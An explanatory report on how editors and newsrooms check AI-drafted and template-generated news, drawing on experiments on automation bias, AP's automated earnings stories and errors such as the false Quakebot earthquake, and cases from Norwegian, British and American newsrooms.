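Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Both findings are weak evidence about professional editors, because the participants were solving trick puzzles for small sums with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They were also asking it for answers rather than checking a text to be published under their name. The model's age matters less than usual, because the researchers instructed it to give the wrong answers.

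Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond puzzles. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* cites a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which people using ChatGPT for difficult tasks were about 20 percent less likely to recommend the right course of action. ChatGPT's convincing but incorrect analysis misled many of them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice from an AI made people less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate. A fluent draft could plausibly make an editor less inclined to hold a story she is unsure about until she can phone someone. However, the researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as strong when its advice is usually right.

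### Does it matter who people think wrote the draft?

A trial from January 2026 comes closer to office work. According to its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, researchers at Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm BCG, asked people to review human-resources or finance documents containing planted errors. SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that the researchers gave 1,261 managers and executives five documents and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, another that they came from a human colleague called Alex, and the rest that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3.

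Across the full sample, the groups differed only slightly, which suggests that people don't automatically check a document less carefully when they believe a machine wrote it. Some of the poor checking in other experiments may reflect how people check any document a colleague hands them.

The label did seem to affect managers whose companies already treat AI as an "employee". They monitored Alex-3's work 16 percent less intensively than the unnamed tool's and relied more on other people to catch what they missed. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarizes the results more dramatically, saying that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. It mentions no subgroup, but the 18 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the small differences across the full sample unless it comes from managers at companies that already treat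 AI this way.

A subgroup result needs to be replicated before any company redesigns its workflow around it, particularly when the overall effect is small. The researchers also counted only 813 responses as reliable. If they excluded mainly careless participants, the remaining managers were probably better reviewers than average. Every document contained errors, so participants who found some in the first one had good reason to keep looking.

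### Journalists and editors

Experiments that measure how many planted faults news editors catch in AI copy are hard to find. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) argues that newsrooms need evaluations that reflect their own workflows and standards to learn which approaches help journalists.

The closest substitute is the field study in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*. For 14 weeks, five student journalists turned news articles into short videos, usually with scripts that GPT-4 had drafted. An editor who reviewed each video before publication found 34 problems in the students' first versions and attributed 26 to the AI. In a shorter study of two professional television journalists, the AI was responsible for nine of 14 problems.

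The journalists reported editing about half the text of these scripts, and they had to speak the lines on camera. One of the professionals still delivered a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked what it meant, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

The counts don't give a catch rate, because nobody recorded how many faults the journalists removed before filming or how many the editor missed. They may also overstate how many errors came from the AI, because the editor attributed incorrect information in an AI-drafted script to the AI even when a journalist had since edited the script. The most common major problem in the students' videos was an overly positive tone, so the study is better evidence about wrong emphasis than about invented facts.

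The study does offer some support for having a separate editor, who noticed things that the people in front of the camera had accepted. The journalists also improved with coaching, and neither professional's third video needed any changes. But there were only two of them, and they were learning a new video format, so they might have improved just as much without getting any better at checking AI. The editor was also one of the researchers, and presumably more alert to machine-made errors than a busy news editor would be.

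A proper experiment with a realistic fault rate would require a lot of reading. To distinguish a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 65 percent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need each group of editors to see about 170 faulty drafts. If one draft in five is faulty, each group would have to read 850 drafts, which would take 71 hours at five minutes each. If one in 50 is faulty, each group would have to read 8,500 drafts, which would take about 700 hours. The true requirement is higher, because one editor's results on different drafts tend to be similar. Researchers therefore have good reason to fill their experiments with faults, even though this makes the task less like the reviewer's job.

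### Highlighting doubtful claims

The best-documented way to help people check AI-written text is to mark the passages that need attention. In a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, 140 of Accenture's research professionals had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries using ChatGPT's output, according to Fortune (2024). The experiment used three colours of highlighting, according to Stackpole in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information. Orange marked statements that might be untrue, and blue showed material from the prompt that was missing from the output.

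The researchers randomly assigned people to see all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds or none. Two kinds gave the best balance, leading people to find more inaccuracies and omissions without slowing them down much. In *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024), the researchers also report higher accuracy without a significant increase in time. Stackpole doesn't give the size of the effects, so her account doesn't show whether highlighting would be enough help for a reviewer who catches only a third of faults.

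The blue text is the most interesting part because it shows what the draft left out. If an editor pastes a company's press release into the prompt and the draft omits the finance chief's departure, the sentence about it could appear in blue below the story. But a 200-word story leaves out most of a long press release, so that sentence might be in the middle of a page of blue text.

Orange and purple carry a different risk, because an editor may treat everything without an orange mark as safe, and purple could have much the same effect as an "already fact-checked" note. Fortune describes the highlighting as part of a hypothetical tool, and a working detector will sometimes mark true statements and overlook false ones. To measure the risk, researchers would have to count the faults that reviewers miss in unmarked and wrongly marked text, as well as those the colours help them find.

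Participants who saw the highlighting were no more likely to say that it had made them more accurate. Gosline, the MIT researcher who led the work, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. The benefit may also have been too small for any one person to notice over two summaries.

### Sources, delays and answering first

Other remedies have been studied for longer, in experiments where people take advice from software. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several that used incorrect AI answers. In one, people made decisions about nutrition with the help of "cognitive forcing", features that make users think before they accept a suggestion, such as a delay or a request for their own answer first. Another compared answers with and without explanations and sources. A third compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in a medical search engine's answers.

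These experiments measure outcomes such as whether people disagree with the AI, rely on its incorrect answers or decide correctly. An editor has a harder job because she has to find the one wrong claim among dozens in a news draft. The remedies therefore need separate tests on drafts, and are unlikely to work equally well for every kind of fault.

Linked sources should help most with wrong figures and invented quotes, if the reviewer opens them. They can't help much with omissions, because the draft has no sentence to attach a link to. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* warns that some methods for reducing hallucinations can leave users to do the verification if nothing properly checks the evidence. This would happen, for example, if a reviewer received a draft with 15 links and had no time to open them.

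A forced delay is easy to add, but it doesn't ensure that the editor checks the draft. She may spend the 30 seconds before the "approve" button appears comparing the draft with the press release or reading her email. An experiment on delays would need to record whether people open the source as well as how long they wait.

Of these methods, having reviewers answer first is the most promising for catching omissions. This takes a minute for a puzzle, but for a news story it would mean writing the whole story, which would cancel the time saved. It would be more realistic for reviewers to list the five key facts before opening the draft. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of editors the same press releases and faulty drafts, and asking only one group to make the list first. They should count the time spent making the list as part of the editing burden.

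## News written from data by templates

The experiments described so far concern people who read drafts before publication. Publishers that generate news from templates mostly stopped doing this years ago and now check the data and the rules instead.

### The Associated Press's earnings stories

Until 2014, reporters at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, wrote about 300 stories on company earnings each quarter. In June of that year, AP announced that software would produce up to 4,400 (Poynter, 2014). By early 2015, the software was producing more than 3,000 a quarter.

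Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how AP automated earnings stories. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research, a financial data firm, enter figures from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases in a feed designed for AP. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, turns the feed into sentences. Philana Patterson, an AP editor who had written thousands of earnings stories, worked out the rules with her colleagues. A reporter has a rough sense of when a company has badly missed analysts' forecasts, but the software needed exact ranges for large and small misses, and a rule for when a miss belongs in the headline.

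At first, AP had people approve each automated story before publishing it. In July 2014 its managing editor, Lou Ferrara, told Poynter (2014) that people had checked every story so far and that "the tap isn't fully open yet". Editors read every story for the first quarter, looking for errors in both the data and the text. When testing revealed a fault, AP worked with Zacks and Automated Insights to prevent it from recurring. After that quarter, AP published most of the stories without an editor reading them first.

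AP used to aim to publish 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a company's press release. Nieman Reports says the Wordsmith software could publish up to 500 words as little as one minute after the data came out. That seems to be the best case, because Ed deHaan, an accounting researcher who studied the stories, says they appear a few hours after the press release. Much of the delay may come from the analysts, who have to read the release and enter the figures before the software can start.

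All the published claims about accuracy come from AP or its supplier. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an interview on AP's website, Patterson said AP made "far fewer errors" than when reporters wrote the stories by hand. Poynter (2015) found the same phrase in a press release from Automated Insights. Patterson also told Nieman Reports that the error rate had fallen, but declined to give figures.

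Nobody reads most of these stories before publication, so Patterson's claim means that unchecked machine drafts have a lower fault rate than AP's hand-written stories had. This is plausible, since AP's standards editor recalled that reporters under stress were prone to mix up revenue and income. But AP now publishes so many more stories that the number of faulty ones could still have risen. If 2 percent of the 300 hand-written stories a quarter had a fault, AP published six faulty ones each quarter. With 3,500 stories, the rate would have to fall below 0.17 percent for AP to publish fewer than six.

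The only figure AP gave is that the algorithm caused two published errors in about the first year. At 3,000 stories a quarter, that is about one error per 6,000 stories. This rate excludes errors in the data, which AP says are the only kind it still sees.

Accounts of the time saved also differ. White quotes Patterson as saying that automation freed about 20 percent of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, while Nieman Reports puts the saving at 20 percent of the whole business desk's time. If the desk had spent a quarter of its time on earnings, Patterson's figure would equal only 5 percent of the desk's time.

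AP kept people working on stories about the largest companies. In 2015 its staff added reporting and context to every story about 80 companies, and editors reviewed those about another 220 and expanded some of them. The total of 300 is about the number of stories AP used to write by hand. AP published the other 3,200 or so stories a quarter, mostly about companies it had not covered before, without anyone reading them first. This is a sensible use of editors' time if errors about large companies do the most harm. But a story about a small company may be the only coverage it gets, leaving readers with nothing to compare it with.

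### What the stories did to trading

Some investors act on these stories. Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by deHaan, Elizabeth Blankespoor and Christina Zhu of 2,433 smaller companies that AP had not covered before. AP introduced the stories in stages, so the researchers could compare companies that already had them with companies that didn't. The stories contained no new information, which made it easier to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the companies' results.

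After AP began automated coverage of a company's results, trading in its shares within two days of the results rose by 11 percent on average. It also became easier to buy or sell shares without moving the price, and the researchers found no sign of extra volatility. In IR Impact's *How robo-journalism is redefining results reporting*, deHaan gives an increase of 38 percent, but this is over three days and relative to the sample average, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to IR Impact's *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage* (2018), some other academic reports suggest that automated stories expose retail investors to more risk.

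The increase in trading makes errors in the stories more harmful, and it is not evidence that the stories are accurate. Blankespoor thinks the extra traders are casual investors rather than professionals with a live news terminal. If so, the people most likely to act on a story no editor has read are also among the least likely to notice a wrong figure in it.

### Checking the feed, the rules and the odd values

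In July 2015 Netflix published its results just as it split its stock seven for one, so every old share became seven new ones, each worth about a seventh as much. The feed from Zacks didn't reflect the split, and AP's story therefore wrongly reported that the share price had fallen 71 percent and that earnings per share had missed forecasts. Adjusted for the split, the price had more than doubled since January. A new share was worth 29 percent of the old January price, so seven of them were worth 203 percent.

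AP corrected its story, but uncorrected copies stayed online at outlets that had republished it. Patterson said it was wrong to blame automation for bad data, and Ferrara, according to Silicon Republic, said mistakes were bound to happen eventually. It is fair to call this a data error, but AP could still have caught it. Wordsmith had no check for unusual values, and a 71 percent fall at a company like Netflix is unusual enough to justify a phone call.

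An alarm of this kind adds little work for editors. If one in 100 of AP's 3,500 stories a quarter reported that a share price had moved by more than half, an editor would have 35 stories to check, which would take about three hours.

A simple limit misses typing errors that produce a believable number, but software can catch some of them by comparing figures. The Associated Press's *AT&T* (2025), an automated story from October, gives a quarterly profit of $9.31 billion and earnings of $1.29 per share. Dividing the profit by the earnings per share gives about 7.2 billion shares. If an analyst had mistyped the earnings as $2.19, the result would have been 4.3 billion, and a company's share count rarely falls 40 percent in three months. The same test could reveal a stock split if the feed gave earnings per new share, but it would not catch a wrong revenue figure.

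Editors can test the rules by reading one example of every kind of story the template can produce. If a company can make a profit or a loss, can beat, meet or miss forecasts, and can do better or worse than in the previous quarter and than a year earlier, there are 24 combinations (2 × 3 × 2 × 2). An editor can read all of them in two hours. Aftershock, an Oregon Public Broadcasting app that describes how a large earthquake would affect a user's address, has 384 combinations, which would take 32 hours to read.

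These tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Patterson said that even after listing as many variables as you can, "you might not think of every variable". A stock split is one example. The data can also change after testing. The Tow Center's *For News Organizations* warns that problems arise when a source changes the structure of its data, as often happens with figures that software copies from websites. Tests on the feed therefore have to run with every delivery.

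Upstream checking can also catch faults that can't be seen in a single story. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used software from the company Narrative Science to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most early drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong place. Editors marked up the drafts, and developers then changed the code. The editors also limited comparisons to schools in the same district or state, because economic conditions and policies vary too much between distant places. Someone reading one profile would probably not have noticed an unfair comparison, since both schools' figures would have been correct.

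### RADAR's local stories

In Britain, RADAR (Reporters and Data and Robots) sells stories of this kind to local newspapers and websites. The Press Association, the national news agency now called PA Media, set it up with the London start-up Urbs Media, using funding from Google. A RADAR journalist finds a story in a government dataset with figures for each area, adds national background and writes a template.

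Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019) reports that RADAR's five reporters each wrote about two templates a week and that each template produced about 200 local versions. That makes about 2,000 stories a week, which fits RADAR's average of about 8,000 a month. In a 40-hour week, a reporter can spend 20 hours on each template, or six minutes per version. RADAR therefore uses about as much human time per story as a desk that reads every draft for five minutes, but RADAR's time includes the reporting, and its staff do most of the work before the software writes anything.

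RADAR has since grown, publishing 630 projects with more than 38 million words in one year, according to an article in the newsletter News Machines. RADAR's editor, Lesley-Anne Kelly, says that "everything is checked by human journalists". She probably means the templates and the data, because the same article lists fully automated daily stories about food hygiene ratings. Reading 38 million words at 250 a minute would take over 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The software also has rules for missing data, confidential figures and outliers.

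The newspapers that buy the stories can add a second check. RADAR supplied figures showing that a quarter of calls to a health service helpline ended with the caller going to an emergency department, and the Midlands News Association used them as the starting point for a page about pressure on the service. A reporter who phones the local hospital for such a story may learn of an explanation for the figure that isn't in the dataset.

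How often newspapers rework the stories they are sent depends on the publisher. An audit of RADAR's stories from October 2018 found that print titles reworked about half of them and online titles about one in five. JPI Media, a newspaper chain, published 95 percent as supplied, apart from local headlines and minor changes. The newspapers that most need cheap stories presumably also have the fewest reporters to check them.

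Editing an automated story doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Journalists often edit automated news before publication because they find it lacking in narrative and editorial quality, according to the study *What Comes After the Algorithm* (2024). However, in *Audience Reception of News Articles Made with Various Levels of Automation*, Stalph, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Thurman (2023) found that readers understood hand-written articles, and the numbers in them, better than automated articles, whether or not journalists had edited the automated text. Their result concerns comprehension, so a local reporter's edits may still have made the stories more accurate or relevant.

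### An earthquake from 1925

Quakebot, a program at the Los Angeles Times, writes short news stories from earthquake alerts sent by the US Geological Survey. It covers earthquakes above magnitude 3.0 and can have a story online in under five minutes.

In June 2017, researchers at Caltech corrected the recorded location of the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. A seismologist at another university had pointed out the mistake, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). A USGS spokeswoman told the local radio station KCBX that software had misinterpreted the correction and triggered an alert. The emailed alert reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake about nine miles from Isla Vista, near Santa Barbara. It gave the date as June 29, 2025, eight years in the future, as CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017) reports. The Los Angeles Times' Quakebot program wrote a story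 from the alert, and an automated tweet announced the earthquake to the newspaper's followers.

A rule that rejected any earthquake with a future date would have stopped the story without delaying a real one. *California earthquake alarm sounded* says that few other news organisations reacted to the alert because of that date, so an editor might have caught the error at a glance. No seismologist had reviewed the alert, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, and the Times sent its tweet automatically. Two years earlier, Nieman Reports had written that Times reporters reviewed Quakebot's stories before publishing them. Either the paper had dropped that step by 2017 or the automated tweet bypassed it.

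The USGS announced on Twitter shortly afterwards that the alert was false, posted a fuller explanation within half an hour and emailed subscribers a correction about an hour after the first message, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017). The Times deleted its tweet and explained that the earthquake had happened in 1925. The error was unusually easy to discover. LAist points out that the supposed earthquake was stronger than the one that hit Northridge in 1994, yet nobody had felt anything. A wrong revenue figure for a small company would be harder to notice and could stay online for years.

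Automatic tests should be the first check on alerts about large earthquakes, because readers need these alerts fastest and a human reviewer might be taking cover from the same earthquake. An editor could then review each alert that passes, if that takes seconds rather than minutes. These alerts are rare enough that reviewing them would take little of the editor's time, and a false one can frighten a whole city.

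### When light review is enough

Anya Belz, a computer scientist at the University of Brighton, argues in *AI-powered journalism* that human editors must carefully check automatically generated news for factual errors and missing context. She also warns that bias in the source data can pass into the articles.

Her report covers both RADAR and Monok, a Swedish service that combines extracts from published articles into new ones. Monok changed "7 years-old" to "70 years-old" in one story and described a Palestinian student at Harvard as Greek in another. Editors caught both errors before publication. RADAR's software doesn't rewrite anything, so it can't make this kind of mistake unless the wrong age or nationality is in its data or template. PA Media draws a similar distinction, letting some template stories go out fully automatically but requiring human approval for everything its newer generative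 AI tools produce.

For factual errors, Belz's advice is too strict for templates but about right for software that composes its own sentences. A template has a limited set of sentences, which editors can test in advance, and its data comes in labelled fields, which software can check. Neither is true of the language-model drafts that some Norwegian and American newspapers now use.

Her warning about source data applies to templates too. United Robots, another Swedish company, once received wrong football scores, and its software wrote headlines based on them. Bias is harder to notice than a wrong score. Suppose a police force begins recording minor thefts that it used to ignore. A template would report that crime has risen in every district the force covers, and an editor who checked the stories against the official figures would find nothing wrong. Somebody has to ask how the police collected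 the figures, preferably before writing the template.

She is also right about context. The AT&T story reported earnings of $1.29 per share, but only 54 cents after adjusting for "non-recurring gains". It doesn't explain what those gains were, though they made up 58 percent of the reported earnings per share. According to Nieman Reports, AP left more analytical facts out of its automated stories because it feared that the added complexity would cause errors. Having an editor read such a story before publication wouldn't help much unless the editor also had time to find out where the gains came from and add a sentence.

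An error in a template or in the software around it can recur in every story. AP's automated stories about AT&T, the New York Times Company and the freight company ArcBest all repeat their datelines. The AT&T story, for example, opens with "DALLAS (AP) — DALLAS (AP) —". The copies are on two different websites, which suggests that the error arose before the stories reached them, though both sites could have added it. An editor reading any of the stories would probably have deleted the repetition. If the repeated error were a wrong formula, AP would have to correct the rule and every story already published, and hope that its customers replaced their copies.

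## Newsrooms where language models draft and journalists check

The Associated Press stopped having editors read most of its template stories once it trusted the rules. Newsrooms that use language models have not yet done the same, and most of those described below say that a journalist reads every draft. The newsrooms differ in how much that journalist already knows about the story and how much time she has to check the draft.

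### Summaries at two Norwegian newspapers

Norwegian newspapers began publishing AI-written summaries of their articles in 2023. That September, VG, the country's largest newspaper, ran a summary reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. He had dressed up as a Viking for a photo shoot, and the mistake came from a single misread word, according to Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*. Newsrooms kept the summaries but had a person check them before publication.

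In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026), a professor of information science at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations how much time journalists spend checking AI drafts. None had measured it, so the times he reports are estimates. He discloses that his research centre is partly funded by Schibsted Media, which owns VG and the regional daily Bergens Tidende, and by Bergens Tidende itself. He is also preparing a grant application with the third organisation, a small local paper.

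At VG, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

The rejection rate doesn't show what share of faulty suggestions the second model caught, because it may have rejected some good suggestions and passed some faulty ones. Suppose 20 suggestions in 100 are faulty, and the second model rejects 16 of them along with one good one. If the rejected suggestions aren't retried, the journalist sees 83 suggestions, of which four, or about 5 percent, are faulty. She has far fewer faults to fix, but she may miss a larger share of them, because people tend to do so when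 faults are rare.

Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 stories of its own a day. For now it doesn't let AI write them, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it, and then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that checking takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. The table combines his estimates in three ways.

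| Minutes per summary | Fast check, slow writing | Middle of each range | Slow check, fast writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's check | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Editor's check | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Writing by hand | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Time saved | 3.9 | 1.5 | −1 |

With 20 stories a day, the newsroom could save 78 minutes or lose 20. In the middle case it saves half an hour, or 1.5 minutes per story, before anyone fixes faulty summaries. Vold guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix. If a fix takes as long as writing the summary by hand, fixes add an average of 0.4 minutes per story and reduce the saving to 1.1 minutes.

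The result depends heavily on whether the editor would also spend a minute or two on a summary the reporter had written by hand. If she would, her time shouldn't be counted against the AI, and using AI saves a minute even with the slow check. Trattner claims only that the reporter can check a summary faster than she can write one, which is true throughout Vold's range.

The usual faults are clumsy grammar and summaries that miss the point the reporter considers most important. Vold says that hallucinations almost never occur and that, as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. A count of fixes includes only the faults somebody noticed. If the reporter and editor together catch 80 percent, 12.5 percent of the drafts are faulty and 2.5 percent of the published summaries still have a fault, or about one every two or three days. Most of those faults would presumably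 be awkward sentences.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". She was talking about AI-generated content in general, while Vold meant summaries of a text the reporter had just finished. To explain the difference, Trattner suggests that a narrow task produces fewer errors and that a reviewer who knows the material spots them faster, but he says he can't separate the two effects. A newsroom could separate them by having a reporter who hadn't worked on the story check some of the summaries.

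He contrasts the newspaper with ordinary offices. A survey by the software company Workday of 3,200 employees who use AI found that rework used up nearly 40 percent of the time AI had saved. In another survey, by BetterUp and Stanford researchers, American employees said it took nearly two hours to deal with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. These are self-reports, mostly about longer documents, but his explanation is sensible. Unlike the reporter, who already knows the right answer, an office worker checking a colleague's AI-written report first has to find it out.

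VG also uses AI for broader work. According to an account on OpenAI's site, one tool offers journalists "buddies" for jobs such as correcting grammar, writing fact boxes and adapting stories for younger readers, and a journalist checks everything before publication. Corrected punctuation is quick to check, but a new fact box may need as much checking as a short article.

An experiment called VGX went less smoothly. According to News Machines, VG showed other newsroom leaders the experiment's errors, which included treating a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news, mixing Norwegian and Swedish in one story, and naming the Swedish king as Norway's head of state. The model's internal reasoning also leaked into a published summary. Any Norwegian reader would notice most of these errors, so even a quick check should catch them.

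### An election quiz made by an intern

Reisjå and Løvlie studied work that was harder to check, during Norway's 2025 parliamentary election. They conducted 13 interviews with nine people at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet. Four were managers responsible for AI, interviewed before and after the election. The other five were journalists who worked on quizzes that ask voters about political issues and show them which parties they agree with. People completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes, so one wrong answer in a quiz could mislead many voters.

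TV2 assigned the work on its quiz to a student intern, who understood that the experienced political journalists had other priorities. She had a background in politics and some training in assessing AI output. To find the parties' positions in their programmes, she used one of TV2's own tools and Google's NotebookLM, which she preferred for its clear references. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but often didn't when it looked right. She attributed four or five errors in the final quiz to her own checking or to problems of definition.

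A colleague caught another fault before publication. One AI-generated question used the term "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern didn't know this, but an economics journalist noticed it when the intern sent the quiz round for comments. The intern then removed the term. She probably couldn't have found the fault by comparing the question with its source, since the term wasn't false. Reisjå and Løvlie point out that the catch depended on the colleague having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the colleague's knowledge, and the newsroom still having somebody who knew the subject.

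The most experienced quiz maker in the study used AI the least. NRK had added parties and questions to its quiz because it expected AI to make the work faster. The quiz maker found errors in the output, some serious, and decided that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. He stopped using the tool but still had to produce the bigger quiz, which he called "an insane amount of work". If he had known less about politics, he might have found fewer errors and reported that the tool saved him time. When newsrooms ask staff whether AI saves time, the weakest reviewers are therefore likely to give some of the most favourable answers.

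At Dagbladet, the quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers differed. This is a quick way to find some errors, but it misses any that both systems make.

NRK also tried to use AI to check politicians' claims during live debates, at first for viewers and later only as an aid for presenters. A debate contained perhaps 300 claims, and the software couldn't identify the three that journalists thought were worth checking. In a separate project on TikTok videos, the manager concluded that staff couldn't go through 10,000 AI-generated fact-checks, just as they couldn't watch 10,000 videos. In both cases the software could produce far more than the staff could review.

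Over the same period, the newsrooms told readers less about their use of AI. In January 2025, all four newsrooms' policies required clear labels on content made with AI's help. By October, Dagbladet had dropped its labels because, it said, AI was now involved in so many parts of the writing. VG replaced its rule with a vaguer promise to explain how AI is included in its journalism. At the time of the election, both papers put a link to general information about AI at the bottom of every article. None of the quizzes carried a label, which makes it harder for readers to guess where an odd question came from.

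Reisjå and Løvlie describe a "Catch-22" in which newsrooms need human expertise to catch the AI's errors, but heavy use of AI may erode that expertise, as Bainbridge argued about automation in general. *On Controlled Change* (2025), by Tomás Dodds and colleagues, is more reassuring. It concludes from interviews with 13 media workers in the Netherlands that journalists set the terms on which they use AI and don't see it as an inherent threat to their professional authority.

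Both studies can be right, because a newsroom can decide how to use a tool without being able to spot its mistakes. The Norwegian newsrooms had guidelines and training, and they shelved several ambitious plans because the technology wasn't good enough, all of which fits the Dutch findings. TV2 was in control when it gave the quiz to an intern, but it overestimated how far AI could make up for her inexperience.

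The erosion of skill is still a prediction. Ten months is a short time for expertise to fade, and interviews don't test what people know. Reisjå was on leave from NRK while she did the research, which gave her access but, as the paper acknowledges, carries a risk of bias. The study also doesn't show that the intern would have made fewer errors by hand. Its best evidence is about staffing, where AI made it seem reasonable to give the job to a beginner, who then had to do the checking.

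### Cleveland.com's rewrite desk

Joshua Newman, who works on Chris Quinn's rewrite desk at Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT to write articles from reporters' notes. Newman checks each article, and then the reporter who supplied the notes checks it too. According to CJR, they have found that the AI is most likely to get quotes wrong. The reporter is well placed to notice misquotes because she conducted the interview.

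Quinn argues that the desk lets a much smaller newsroom do more reporting. The staff has shrunk from about 400 in the late 1990s to 71, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*. The desk mostly produces short, simple stories from three suburban counties, where the paper cut back its coverage when it closed most of its outlying bureaus. Quinn says the desk frees a workday a week for each reporter by taking over the writing. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters write as many stories as before and spend the extra time in the field. One of them, Hannah Drown, used the time to sit at kitchen tables with people whose farmland may become an industrial site.

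If Newman works on the desk full time, that uses five working days a week, so the desk has to give more than five reporters their extra day before the newsroom as a whole gains any time. It could still be worthwhile with fewer reporters if a day of reporting is worth more to the paper than a day of editing. However, The Spokesman-Review reports that the reporters in these counties now have to file four stories a day, which leaves two hours for each story, including interviews, notes, the final check and coffee with the mayor or police chief.

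Atassi says hallucinations occur but none has made it into print. This claim is more plausible for invented quotes than for omissions, because people are likely to complain about quotes they never gave.

Stories normally carry only the reporter's name, but a reporter who did little more than forward a press release or a meeting transcript shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk". Reporters probably know the least about these stories, so their final check is probably weakest on them. Newman would have to compare these stories with the original documents himself.

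Much of the public criticism was about whether a reporter who doesn't write is still a journalist. A HuffPost editor said Quinn should resign, and the American Press Institute complained that he hadn't explained how AI improves the journalism. The objections from inside the newsroom had more to do with checking. Four current and former journalists told The Spokesman-Review anonymously that AI had harmed quality and morale, and one said the AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails. Quinn replied that a reporter and an editor review every one. Both could be true, since a review can be very quick. Knowing how many minutes reviewers spend on each draft and how many corrections they make would help settle the matter.

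Another staff member was criticised in their annual review for not using AI enough. VG also tracks how many of its journalists use AI and has set a target of 80 percent. NRK's quiz maker tried the tool, found that checking took too long and stopped using it. Targets like these are risky because they discourage people from doing the same.

Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told The Spokesman-Review that AI struggles to judge which sources are credible, what matters to a community and what the main point of a story should be. Drown says she still outlines her stories and decides what the news is, which is a good answer to that concern as long as reporters have time to do it. Quinn has also suggested giving Newman's kind of job to recent graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. That would resemble TV2's arrangement with its intern, except that the reporter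 would still check the draft.

### Seven stories in a day, or 52

At the business magazine Fortune, Nick Lichtenberg has a language model draft his stories, edits them and is the last person to check them. Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?* relays figures from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal profile of him. By then he had written over 600 AI-assisted stories, including seven in one day. AI-assisted stories, most of them his, brought in nearly 20 percent of Fortune's web traffic in the second half of 2025.

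Those 600 stories took him about nine months, or roughly three per working day, which is over two and a half hours each. That average leaves time for a proper check, but his fastest work may not. He said that one story, about Disney's new chief executive, took ten minutes to get online.

According to the Journal, Lichtenberg goes back to the original documents and contacts companies for comment, but admits that he is less thorough than a magazine's fact-checkers. In *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*, he told Simon and Adami that he does "hyper-speed checking" of numbers and quotes across several documents. He edited dozens of stories a day before he used AI, so he has more practice at this than most. He also said that his brain sometimes gets tired and that he has had "AI brain fry", fatigue from monitoring the output of several AI tools.

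Lichtenberg's editor says most of the stories are at least "50% me", with "me" meaning Lichtenberg. That describes how much of a story he wrote, but one wrong figure in the rest would still require a correction. How hard a draft is to check depends on what he gives the AI. If he gives it a bank's research note, he can compare the draft with that one document. Sometimes he gives it only a headline to write from, and then he also has to judge the sources it chose.

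Quartz, another business publication, publishes far more under one name. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found at least 52 articles published by the same writer on 8 October, on subjects from dog breeds to the stock market. He estimates that the writer produces around 20,000 words a day, mostly by rewriting other sources. Waugh infers that the writer uses AI, and an AI detector's result for one feature article supports this.

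One person handling 52 articles in an eight-hour day has about nine minutes for each. They could easily read all 20,000 words, which would take 80 minutes at 250 words a minute. Comparing each article with its source for five minutes would take over four hours, leaving about four minutes per article to find the subject, prompt the AI and publish the result. Someone could just about do this for a day, but it is hard to imagine anyone doing it carefully for months.

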